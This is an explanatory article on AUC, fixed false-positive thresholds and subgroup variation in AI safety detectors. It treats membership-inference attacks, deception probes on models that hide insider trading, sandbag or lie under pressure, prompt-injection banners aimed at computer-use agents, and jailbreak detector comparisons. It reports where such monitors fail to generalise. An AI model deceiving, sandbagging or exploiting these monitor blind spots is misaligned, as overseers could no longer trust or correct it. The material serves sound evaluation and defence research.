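# Aggregate scores, decision thresholds and subgroups in AI safety evaluation

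## Scores, thresholds and the area under the curve

Many safety measures for AI systems depend on a detector, a program that reads a request, a conversation or the internal activity of a model and estimates how suspicious it is. Developers use detectors to stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to break its own rules), to filter toxic comments and to look for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Evaluators often rank detectors by one number computed over a whole test set, such as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Other parts of safety evaluation also use single numbers, such as an average safety score for chat models and a time horizon for AI agents, which is the length of task that they complete half of the time.

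A ranking of this kind can change on closer inspection. The detector with the higher AUC may catch fewer harmful cases once the operator limits false alarms, and the model with the better average may do worse in one language or against one type of attack. This can happen even when the measurements are correct, because a single number averages over thresholds, languages or attack types. For detectors, the arithmetic is short enough to show in full.

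### From a score to an alarm

A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. The operator chooses a decision threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall or the detection rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that it misses, which equals 1 minus the TPR.

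These measures are much older than AI safety. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) illustrates them with a medical example, in which one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Here the reader acts as the detector, and the rating is the score.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
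|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

If a hospital acts only on scans rated 5, it catches 33 of the 51 abnormal scans, a TPR of 65%, and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 normal ones, an FPR of 3.4%. If it also acts on scans rated 4, the TPR rises to 86% and the FPR to 22%. Including scans rated 3 raises them to 90% and 33%. Only the threshold changes, not the reader's ratings. Each pair of FPR and TPR is an operating point, and a detector in use always operates at one of them.

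Which point to use depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads to human review of a conversation, or to a paying customer being refused, the operator will want a false-positive budget, meaning the highest FPR it will accept. A common example is 1%.

### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves over all its values. The name comes from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second World War. At the lower left corner of the plot, where both rates are 0, the detector never raises an alarm, and at the upper right corner it always does. A perfect detector reaches the upper left corner, while random guessing produces the diagonal from lower left to upper right.

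Analysts usually draw a straight line between two measured points. This is justified because an operator can reach any point on the line by tossing a weighted coin for each input to decide which of the two thresholds to apply, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) point out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*.

The AUC is the area under this curve. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, and for the CT reader it is 0.893. The area also has a meaning as a probability. Draw one harmful case and one benign case at random; the AUC is the chance that the harmful one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

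AUC = P(harmful score > benign score) + ½ P(harmful score = benign score)

The CT ratings confirm this. There are 51 × 58 = 2,958 ways to pair an abnormal scan with a normal one. The abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the two tie in 310, and the normal scan has the higher rating in 161. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 2,642 out of 2,958, which is 0.893 again.

The two definitions agree because each benign case adds a strip of equal width under the curve, and the strip's height is the share of harmful cases that score above that benign case. Adding the strips averages this share over all benign cases, which is the same as averaging over all pairs. Hanley and McNeil stress that the result needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

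A third description of the same number is the most useful one for comparing detectors. The AUC is the average height of the curve, so it is the mean TPR over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each. (Statisticians dispute whether this is the best account of what the AUC averages, a matter that returns with Google's misuse probes.)

### Why researchers adopted the AUC

Machine learning papers used to rank classifiers by accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. The AUC replaced it and is a better measure, because accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe a population where ordinary cases outnumber the interesting ones by 999 to 1. A rule that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate there, and a real detector may have trouble beating it.

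Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, argued for the AUC with an experiment that ranked six learning algorithms on six sets of medical data by both accuracy and AUC. The two rankings mostly agreed, but they differed where an algorithm had learned very little. On data about bleeding after heart surgery, a decision-tree program called C4.5 hardly ever predicted excessive bleeding. Its accuracy looked acceptable because only a quarter of the patients counted as bleeding excessively, but its AUC was very low.

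Bradley thought that reporting a single operating point instead would not solve the problem, because one pair of rates doesn't show what happens when the threshold moves. A small increase in false alarms might bring a large gain in detection, or almost none, which makes it unclear how two systems compare. The AUC doesn't require a threshold. It also doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are, because the TPR is calculated only from harmful cases and the FPR only from benign ones. These properties are useful in safety research because an evaluator can build a test set that is half jailbreaks, without knowing how many jailbreaks real users will send or where the operator will set the threshold, and report an AUC that still applies to a different mix.

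The AUC carries over to real use only if the harmful and benign test cases resemble the ones that occur there. Bradley's recommendation was also narrower than later practice might suggest. He advised using the AUC for "single number" evaluation, or when nobody has yet settled on an operating point. For any one application, he thought the best method was the Neyman-Pearson method from signal detection theory, which fixes the error rate that matters most and then picks the classifier that does best on the other. Hanley and McNeil had given a similar warning. They wrote that the AUC measures a system's intrinsic ability to tell the two classes apart and leaves out the real mix of cases and the relative seriousness of the two errors. They considered this an advantage when studying an imaging method, but an operator choosing a detector needs to take both factors into account.

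### Two detectors whose curves cross

Take two invented detectors, A and B. A's ROC curve joins the points (0, 0), (0.01, 0.60), (0.30, 0.80) and (1, 1), with the FPR first in each pair. B's curve joins (0, 0), (0.01, 0.20), (0.10, 0.90) and (1, 1). The area under each is a sum of one triangle and two trapezoids, and for a trapezoid the area is the width times the average of the two heights:

AUC of A = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.003 + 0.203 + 0.630 = 0.836

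AUC of B = 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.001 + 0.0495 + 0.855 ≈ 0.906

B scores clearly higher overall. But an operator who can accept a false-positive rate of at most 1% would catch 60% of harmful cases with A and only 20% with B.

| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 63% | 51% |
| 6.6% | 64% | 64% |
| 10% | 66% | 90% |
| 30% | 80% | 92% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 6.6%, and A is the better detector below that point while B is better above it. Beyond 1% FPR, A's curve has a slope of 0.20/0.29 ≈ 0.69 and B's has a slope of 0.70/0.09 ≈ 7.78. B's true positive rate is 0.40 lower at 1% FPR, but it gains about 7.09 on A's for each unit of FPR, so the two are equal after another 0.056.

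B's lead comes from high false positive rates. Of its area of 0.906, 0.855 lies at rates above 10%, where the operator would be flagging more than one benign request in ten. The range up to 1%, the only one this operator can use, contributes 0.003 to A's area and 0.001 to B's, so A's threefold advantage there changes the difference in AUC by only 0.002.

### Rare harm and false alarms

On a large service, a budget of 1% may still allow many false alarms. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A threshold with a 1% FPR flags about 9,990 of the 999,000 benign requests. A also flags 600 harmful requests, so about 5.7% of its 10,590 alarms are correct. B flags 200 harmful requests, so about 2.0% of its alarms are correct.

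The share of alarms that are right is the precision. If p is the base rate, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

and the base rate matters a great deal. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, A at the same threshold would raise 610 alarms, 600 of them right, for a precision of 98%. Its TPR and FPR are the same as before. A high precision from a balanced test set therefore reveals little about a service where harm is rare, and *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) makes the general point that with a large skew between the classes even a relatively low FPR can mean many false positives and a low precision.

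A stricter threshold may not help either. A's curve starts as a straight line from the origin, so tightening the threshold there removes true and false alarms in the same proportion, and precision stays at 5.7%. Real curves usually bend, so precision may improve, but how much depends on the far left end of the curve, which hardly affects the AUC.

At any given FPR, the detector with the higher TPR also has the higher precision, whatever the base rate, as the formula shows. Rare harm therefore does not by itself reverse the order of two detectors. But a low base rate pushes the operator towards very low FPRs, where the detectors may rank differently than they do by AUC.

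Davis and Goadrich constructed an extreme example with two ROC curves for a dataset of 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. Curve I had an AUC of 0.813 and curve II an AUC of 0.875. When they plotted precision against recall for the same two rankings, the area under the curve was 0.514 for I and 0.038 for II. Ranking I placed more than half of the positive cases near the very top. With a hundred negatives for every positive, that placement adds a lot to the area under the precision-recall curve but counts for little in the AUC.

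### Dominance and crossing

One detector dominates another if its TPR is at least as high at every FPR in the range under consideration. If it dominates over the whole range from 0% to 100%, its AUC must also be at least as high, because the AUC is the average TPR over that range. The AUC then gives the same order as a comparison at any FPR. If the curves cross, the order depends on where the threshold is set, so the AUC alone cannot determine which detector is better. Later sections test this rule on specific cases.

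"Every threshold" here means every false-positive budget. Two detectors may score on different scales, so comparing both at a score of 0.5 may compare a cautious setting of one with a lax setting of the other.

A higher AUC does not, however, show that a curve dominates, as A and B illustrate. Equal AUCs do not show that two curves coincide either, since Hanley and McNeil note that curves can enclose the same area and still cross. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers under three different limits on the FPR, and a different classifier is best under each limit. They conclude that an ROC plot can be used to identify the best classifier only where one clearly dominates.

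Switching to a precision-recall plot does not avoid this. Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a fixed dataset, one curve dominates in ROC space if and only if it dominates in precision-recall space. At the same recall, two detectors have the same number of true positives, so whichever has fewer false positives has both the lower FPR and the higher precision. So when the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve rank two detectors differently, as in their example with 20 positives, the detectors' curves must cross.

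What should an operator do about a crossing? One answer is to put a price on each error. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per case as

p × (1 − TPR) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm)

and show that only points on the upper boundary of all the curves taken together, their convex hull, can ever have the lowest cost. For A and B the hull has two corners between its ends: A at 1% FPR and B at 10%. With harm at 1 in 1,000, A at 1% is cheapest if a miss costs between about 17 and 300 times as much as a false alarm. From there up to about 9,000 times, B at 10% is cheapest. Neither detector is the better one in general, and the AUC holds none of the information needed to choose.

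The hull also shows that using both detectors can work better than keeping only the one with the higher AUC. At the crossing point, each detector alone catches about 64% of harmful cases at a 6.6% FPR. If the operator instead sends each request at random to A at its 1% setting or B at its 10% setting, choosing B with a probability of about 0.63, the overall FPR is still 6.6% but the TPR rises to about 79%.

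### Partial AUC and results at a threshold

The partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve over a chosen range of FPRs, is a compromise between the full area and a single point. For FPRs from 0% to 1%, it is 0.003 for A and 0.001 for B, out of a possible 0.01. Dividing by the width of the range gives average TPRs of 30% and 10%. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, already presented the partial area and the TPR at a particular FPR alongside the full AUC.

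The partial AUC is still an average over a range of FPRs, and someone has to choose that range. From 0% to 10% FPR, it is about 0.060 for A and 0.051 for B, but an operator running at 10% would catch 66% of positives with A and 90% with B. B's partial AUC overtakes A's only when the range extends to about 14%, well past the point where the curves cross. An evaluator who chooses the range after seeing the curves can therefore often determine which one scores higher.

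The full AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases across all thresholds, but deploying the detector requires choosing one. The partial AUC requires a range rather than a single threshold. TPR at 1% FPR, precision, accuracy and the FNR are all measured at a threshold, and they describe decisions. Reports cause confusion when they use one kind of number to support a claim of the other kind, such as citing a high AUC as evidence that a monitor will catch most attacks.

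Numbers measured at a threshold depend on how the threshold was chosen. A researcher who reports TPR at 1% FPR often picks the threshold that gives exactly 1% on the test data. An operator has to fix the threshold beforehand on calibration data, which is kept apart from both the training data and the test data, and then accept the realised FPR, the rate that this threshold produces on new inputs. Davis and Goadrich likewise say that thresholds for the convex hull should come from a separate tuning set, and that picking the best points on the test data is an error. A small change in FPR can matter a lot at a low base rate. If A's threshold yields a realised FPR of 2% where the operator planned for 1%, the million requests produce 19,980 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 3%.

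The detector that scores best on the pooled test data can still do worse than others on the subgroup that matters to the operator, such as an attack family, a language or a group of people. Even the AUC can differ between the pooled data and each subgroup, as in the case of the toxicity classifiers discussed later.

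## Privacy attacks and deception probes: detection at low false positive rates

In machine learning, the practice of reporting a detector's TPR at a very low FPR comes largely from privacy research. A model can keep traces of its training records. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model guesses whether a given record, such as a patient's scan, was in its training data. Like other detectors, the attack gives each record a score. Members of the training data are the positive cases, and the FPR is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members.

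Researchers used to compare these attacks by AUC or by balanced accuracy (accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members). Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that both are the wrong measure. An attack breaches privacy if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset, but it exposes nobody with any confidence if it only does slightly better than guessing on everybody. False positives also matter more than missed records to an attacker who wants to reconstruct training data, because they directly spoil the result, while missing some records does little harm. Other branches of computer security already designed their detectors around low false positive rates for similar reasons.

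### What an average hides about privacy

The simplest membership attack, published by Yeom and colleagues in 2018, uses the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attack classifies records with low loss as members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss attack reached a balanced accuracy of 60%, which suggests that the model leaks information about which pictures it was trained on.

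However, of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack's better-than-chance accuracy therefore came from recognising pictures that had not been in the training data, which is of no use to an attacker. At every FPR below 20%, it found no more members than random guessing would. This is because some pictures are easy for a model whether or not it was trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership.

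An invented example, adapted from theirs, shows how far an average can mislead. Suppose there are a million members and a million non-members. Attack A recognises 1 member in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everybody else. Attack B has no certain cases, but its guess about any one person is right 50.05% of the time. For A, a random member outscores a random non-member for certain in 0.1% of pairs and half the time in the rest:

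AUC of A = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

B has one operating point, with a TPR of 50.05% and an FPR of 49.95%, and the area under the two straight lines that join it to the corners is also 0.5005. (Carlini and colleagues give about 51% for an attack like A, which is higher than the formula allows.)

At an FPR of 0.00001, an attack wrongly flags 10 of the million non-members. A finds its 1,000 certain members and about 10 more by chance. B can reach this FPR only by flagging a random handful of its suspected members, and about 10 of those flagged will be members. A finds about 100 times as many members as B, and 99% of the people it flags are members, compared with 50% for B. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 33%, and B's tiny lead above that point cancels A's lead below it.

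### How the ranking of attacks changed

Carlini and colleagues then reran earlier attacks under the same conditions, alongside their own new attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with each earlier attack listed by its designers or first designer.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
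| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Yeom (loss attack) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jayaraman | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Among the earlier attacks, the three with the lowest balanced accuracy perform best at an FPR of 0.1%, and of those three, the ones with lower accuracy perform better. Long's attack has the lowest accuracy because it makes confident guesses only about the 10% of pictures that are most unlike the others. In that respect it resembles attack A. The AUC had the same fault as balanced accuracy. The Watson and Sablayrolles attacks had slightly lower AUCs than simpler attacks that found far fewer members at low FPRs.

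The ranking of attacks at low FPR depends on the exact FPR and on the data. Among the earlier attacks, Long's found the most members at an FPR of 0.1%, but it found 0.0% at 0.001%, where the Watson and Sablayrolles attacks still found a few. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, the Sablayrolles attack found 7.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 4.7% for Long's. The loss attack found 0.0% at that FPR, although its balanced accuracy was the highest of the earlier attacks at 78.0%, compared with 69.1% for the Sablayrolles attack.

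LiRA does better by adjusting its test to each picture. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, half with the picture in their training data and half without. The attack fits a bell curve to each half's confidences on the picture, and the score is the ratio of the likelihoods of the target model's confidence under the two curves. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a threshold on the true ratio gives the best possible test at any fixed FPR, but LiRA only estimates that ratio, and its TPR depends heavily on how it does so. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss attack had a TPR of 0.0%. Using a separate threshold for each picture raised this to 1.7%, rescaling the confidences and fitting bell curves then raised it to 5.6%, and querying the model on flipped and shifted copies of the picture raised it to 8.4%.

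LiRA ranks first in every column of the table, so the choice of metric there affects only how large its lead seems. Carlini and colleagues describe it as ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low FPRs. In the table, its TPR is about 4 times that of the best earlier attack at a 0.1% FPR and roughly 20 times at 0.001%. Its lead in balanced accuracy is a few percentage points, and it disappears on a set of Wikipedia text, where LiRA scored 65.6% and the Sablayrolles attack 65.7%. LiRA still had the higher TPR on that text at a 0.1% FPR, 1.4% against 1.0%.

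Several of their other experiments gave a similar result. Versions of LiRA that scored a model's confidence in different ways all had AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. When the attacker trained the shadow models on pictures from a different source, the TPR at low FPRs fell while the AUC rose sharply, which the researchers could not explain. By AUC, the model trained on ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, leaked more than the CIFAR-10 models, but at low FPRs the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack. A developer who used AUC to decide which model was safe to release could have picked one that was easier to attack at low FPRs.

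### Log-log plots and their cost

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and always publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, all FPRs below 0.1% fall in the leftmost thousandth of the plot, which is too narrow for readers to tell curves apart. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so the range below 0.1% fills two-fifths of a plot that runs from 0.001% to 100%. The vertical axis should also be logarithmic because the TPRs in that range are small too. Random guessing is still a straight diagonal line, so readers can easily see where an attack stops being better than chance. The full curve also guards against a lucky choice of FPR, as with Long's attack.

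The recommendation took hold in privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the TPR at low FPRs as the usual way to assess these attacks, though it adds that a reasonable estimate often requires training an impractical number of models. LiRA itself has lasted, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls it the state of the art when enough shadow models are available. Low FPRs also require many negative cases. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 25 pictures and an FPR of 0.001% to a quarter of one, so the smaller figure has meaning only because Carlini and colleagues repeated each attack ten times. (The section on alarms for language-model agents returns to how many benign cases such a claim needs.)

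### Deception probes

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, also look for rare events. A researcher with a background in differential privacy, a mathematical theory of privacy guarantees, has asked them to adopt the same standard. The request concerned activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Anthropic had built some to catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Nearly all the AUCs were around 99%. The published plots zoomed in on FPRs between 0% and 5%, but readers still could not tell the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The researchers who built the probes agreed that better standard metrics would help and replied with a log-log version of their main plot and a table of TPRs at the suggested FPRs.

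A short calculation supports the request. If a detector's TPR at some FPR f is t, its curve can be no higher than t up to f and no higher than 1 after it, so its AUC is at most f × t + (1 − f). Turning this around gives the lowest TPR that a given AUC allows:

TPR at f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / f

At an FPR of 1%, an AUC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90%, but a detector with an AUC of 0.99 could miss every harmful case. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 could also miss every harmful case.

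The best-known deception probes fall on both sides of this line. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published them in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. The researchers feed the model a factual statement as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a logistic regression to tell from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement. They leave out the last five tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) so that the regression cannot simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true.

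Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on much richer material, in which the model hid insider trading, played deceptive roles or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test). The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. By the bound above, an AUC of 0.999 guarantees a high TPR at an FPR of 1% on the same data, but an AUC of 0.96 does not guarantee any detection at that rate.

They also reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the TPR to 73.2%, which means the probe would miss more than a quarter of deceptive responses, while the published figure implied at most 4%. The AUC could not have revealed the error because it does not depend on any threshold. Reporting results at a fixed FPR therefore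 adds a source of error, but this error matters to anyone who deploys the probe, and other researchers could find it because the code was public.

### Results change with the type of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe with the same default instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, using ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. Its mean AUC was 0.689. They also wrote 23 pairs of instructions from a taxonomy of deception, covering such types as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and recorded the best resulting probe for each test set. Five of the ten sets show the range:

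| Test set | Default probe, AUC | Best matched probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A mean of 0.689 describes none of these cases well. The default probe is nearly perfect in the first, where the model lies on explicit instruction, and close to useless on sandbagging. The best probe also varies by case. Probes trained with instructions about concealment work well on sandbagging, while those trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure work well on the pressure set. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it wants to detect and pick a probe for that. However, the right-hand column is an upper limit, because they chose each probe after seeing its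 results on the test set. The best single probe chosen on separate validation data raised the mean only to 0.721.

Activations can contain the relevant information even when a probe scores low. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test set and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind. Training on the target data instead of other data raised the AUC from 0.874 to 0.936 and from 0.706 to 0.950 on two insider-trading sets, and from 0.606 to 0.869 on sandbagging. So a probe can learn to recognise each type of deception from labelled examples, but it generalises poorly to other types, and nobody has labelled examples of the deception that a future model might attempt.

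An AUC below 0.5, like the default probe's 0.374 on known facts, means that the probe tends to rank honest responses as more suspicious than deceptive ones. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found stronger cases in Google's Gemma 3 models, using three datasets: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. Within each dataset, the AUC was at least 0.98. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the results across datasets were as follows:

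| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.147 means that a random deceptive response outscores a random honest one in only about 15% of pairs. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.853, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new type to know that the reversal was necessary. The role-play probe had an AUC of 0.854 on contradicted beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the largest, so a reversal that helped with the largest model would push the smaller one below chance. In another 2026 test, on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play also scored below chance on sandbagging responses, with AUCs between 0.157 and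 0.273. The role-play data consisted of free conversation and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have been detecting format.

Kumar shows that more varied training data can fix part of the problem. Ordinary probes on the largest model fell to chance when the writing style changed, for example to that of a pirate or a poet. Probes whose training data included four such styles had a mean AUC of 0.983 on four others. This experiment did not include unfamiliar types of deception.

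### Fixed false positive rates are still not standard

Newer evaluations of lie detectors have not all adopted a fixed FPR. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure lie detection on four large models by AUC. They use data from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies and honest replies from open-weight models, and report its finding that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie. Cooney and colleagues use balanced accuracy. This is measured at a threshold, which is an improvement for anyone who wants to know about decisions, but it merges the two error rates:

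TPR = FPR + 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1

A balanced accuracy of 0.82 could mean a TPR of 65% at an FPR of 1%, or 84% at 20%. An operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1% could use only the first detector.

Cooney and colleagues' results are still informative because they compare two ways of making a model lie. When they prompted 31 open-weight models to lie, detectors based on activations or word probabilities did fairly well. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, which the model uses when translating into French but denies when asked. On these models, the same detectors' median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. By the formula, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an FPR of 1% would have a TPR of 31%, and one at 0.50 is no better than guessing. Another language model that read the trained models' hidden reasoning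 scored much higher, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

### When the label marks the wrong property

Cooney and colleagues checked those beliefs because a model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They found little evidence of such contrary beliefs in seven families of models that others had trained for this kind of research. If the supposed lies in a test set are not lies, a developer can learn little about lie detection from the detection rate, whether it is high or low.

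Kumar's data raise a similar doubt about what the probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the false-answer cases labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. The probe separated these cases from honest ones about as well as it separated real lies, with AUCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model. It may be responding to an intention to deceive, or only to the instruction in the prompt. Neither the AUC nor the TPR at any FPR can distinguish these explanations.

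Researchers have tested this problem directly on computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate websites on a user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page that the agent will read. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine learning conference, and a closely related paper, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), examine a probe on an open model that reads screenshots.

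In the test data, some screenshots had a banner with malicious instructions and the others had no banner. The probe's AUC was 0.998. The detection rate at a fixed FPR would have looked just as reassuring, because the probe caught 95% of the attacks while flagging 0.5% of the clean screenshots.

Li and colleagues then replaced the malicious text with other content, keeping the banner's position, font and colour the same, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe:

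| Banner content | AUC against screens with no banner | AUC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected meaningless text as well as it detected an attack, and it could not reliably tell the two apart. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* points out that the label marked only the presence of an injected banner, and the probe had learned to predict that label. The study is small, with 20 attacked screenshots in the test set and only five different harmless instructions. The 0.718 result is also consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, so Li and colleagues do not claim that the probe ignores content.

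An even simpler shortcut worked when the attack was hidden in a page's underlying text instead of a banner. Four basic facts about each step, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, separated attacks from clean cases with an AUC of 1.000. The probe's AUCs were 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of hidden text. Length alone was enough to identify the attacks because every attack had added text and no clean case did.

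Setting a stricter FPR cannot correct this kind of fault, because the benign test cases lack the feature that the detector has learned. The 0.5% FPR was measured on screens without banners. On a shopping site where every page has a harmless sale banner, the same threshold could flag nearly all of them.

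## Jailbreak detectors and attack families

Jailbreak detectors, like deception probes, do well on some kinds of input and badly on others. The evidence is better for jailbreak detectors than for deception probes because published jailbreak methods supply many labelled attacks, which researchers group into families by the method that produced them.

Developers of these detectors usually compare them by AUC. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector called MTK and reported that it had a mean AUC of 0.940 across four chat models and ten attack methods, and the best AUC in 31 of the 40 combinations. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) then compared the released version of MTK with other detectors, using thresholds fixed in advance, to measure how many attacks of each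 family a detector catches with the FPR limited to 1% or 5%.

### How the study worked

They tested four detectors that read a model's internals, plus a simple text filter:

- MTK keeps a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts the bank by how close each reference prompt's activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the average position of the ten nearest benign ones. An outlier detector fitted only to benign prompts then scores the sequence of positions.
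- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it trained on the prompt, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that accompany a refusal.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the activations of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.
- The windowed perplexity filter ignores the internals and gives a high score to text that contains improbable stretches.

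The chat models were Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. The twelve attack families were SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three versions of PAP.

The researchers set the threshold using only benign prompts, at the 1 − α quantile of their scores for a false-positive budget of α. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits just below the ten highest scores. With 200 prompts and a budget of 5%, ten prompts again lie above it. They measure the realised false-positive rate on 500 other benign prompts. In the main comparison, the benign prompts came from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot.

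### The order on Llama-3 reverses at 1%

The results for Llama-3 are averages over the twelve families:

| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean TPR, 1% budget | Mean TPR, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

The three best detectors by AUC are MTK, GradSafe and the linear probe, in that order. At a budget of 1%, the order is reversed, and the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK. MTK leads again at 5%, so an operator who picked a detector by AUC would have made the best choice for that budget but the worst of the three for a 1% budget.

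The rule about crossing curves also applies to these averages. The twelve attack families share the same benign prompts, so averaging their ROC curves gives one curve whose area is the mean AUC and whose height at each false positive rate is the mean TPR. The probe's average curve must lie above MTK's at the far left and below it over much of the rest.

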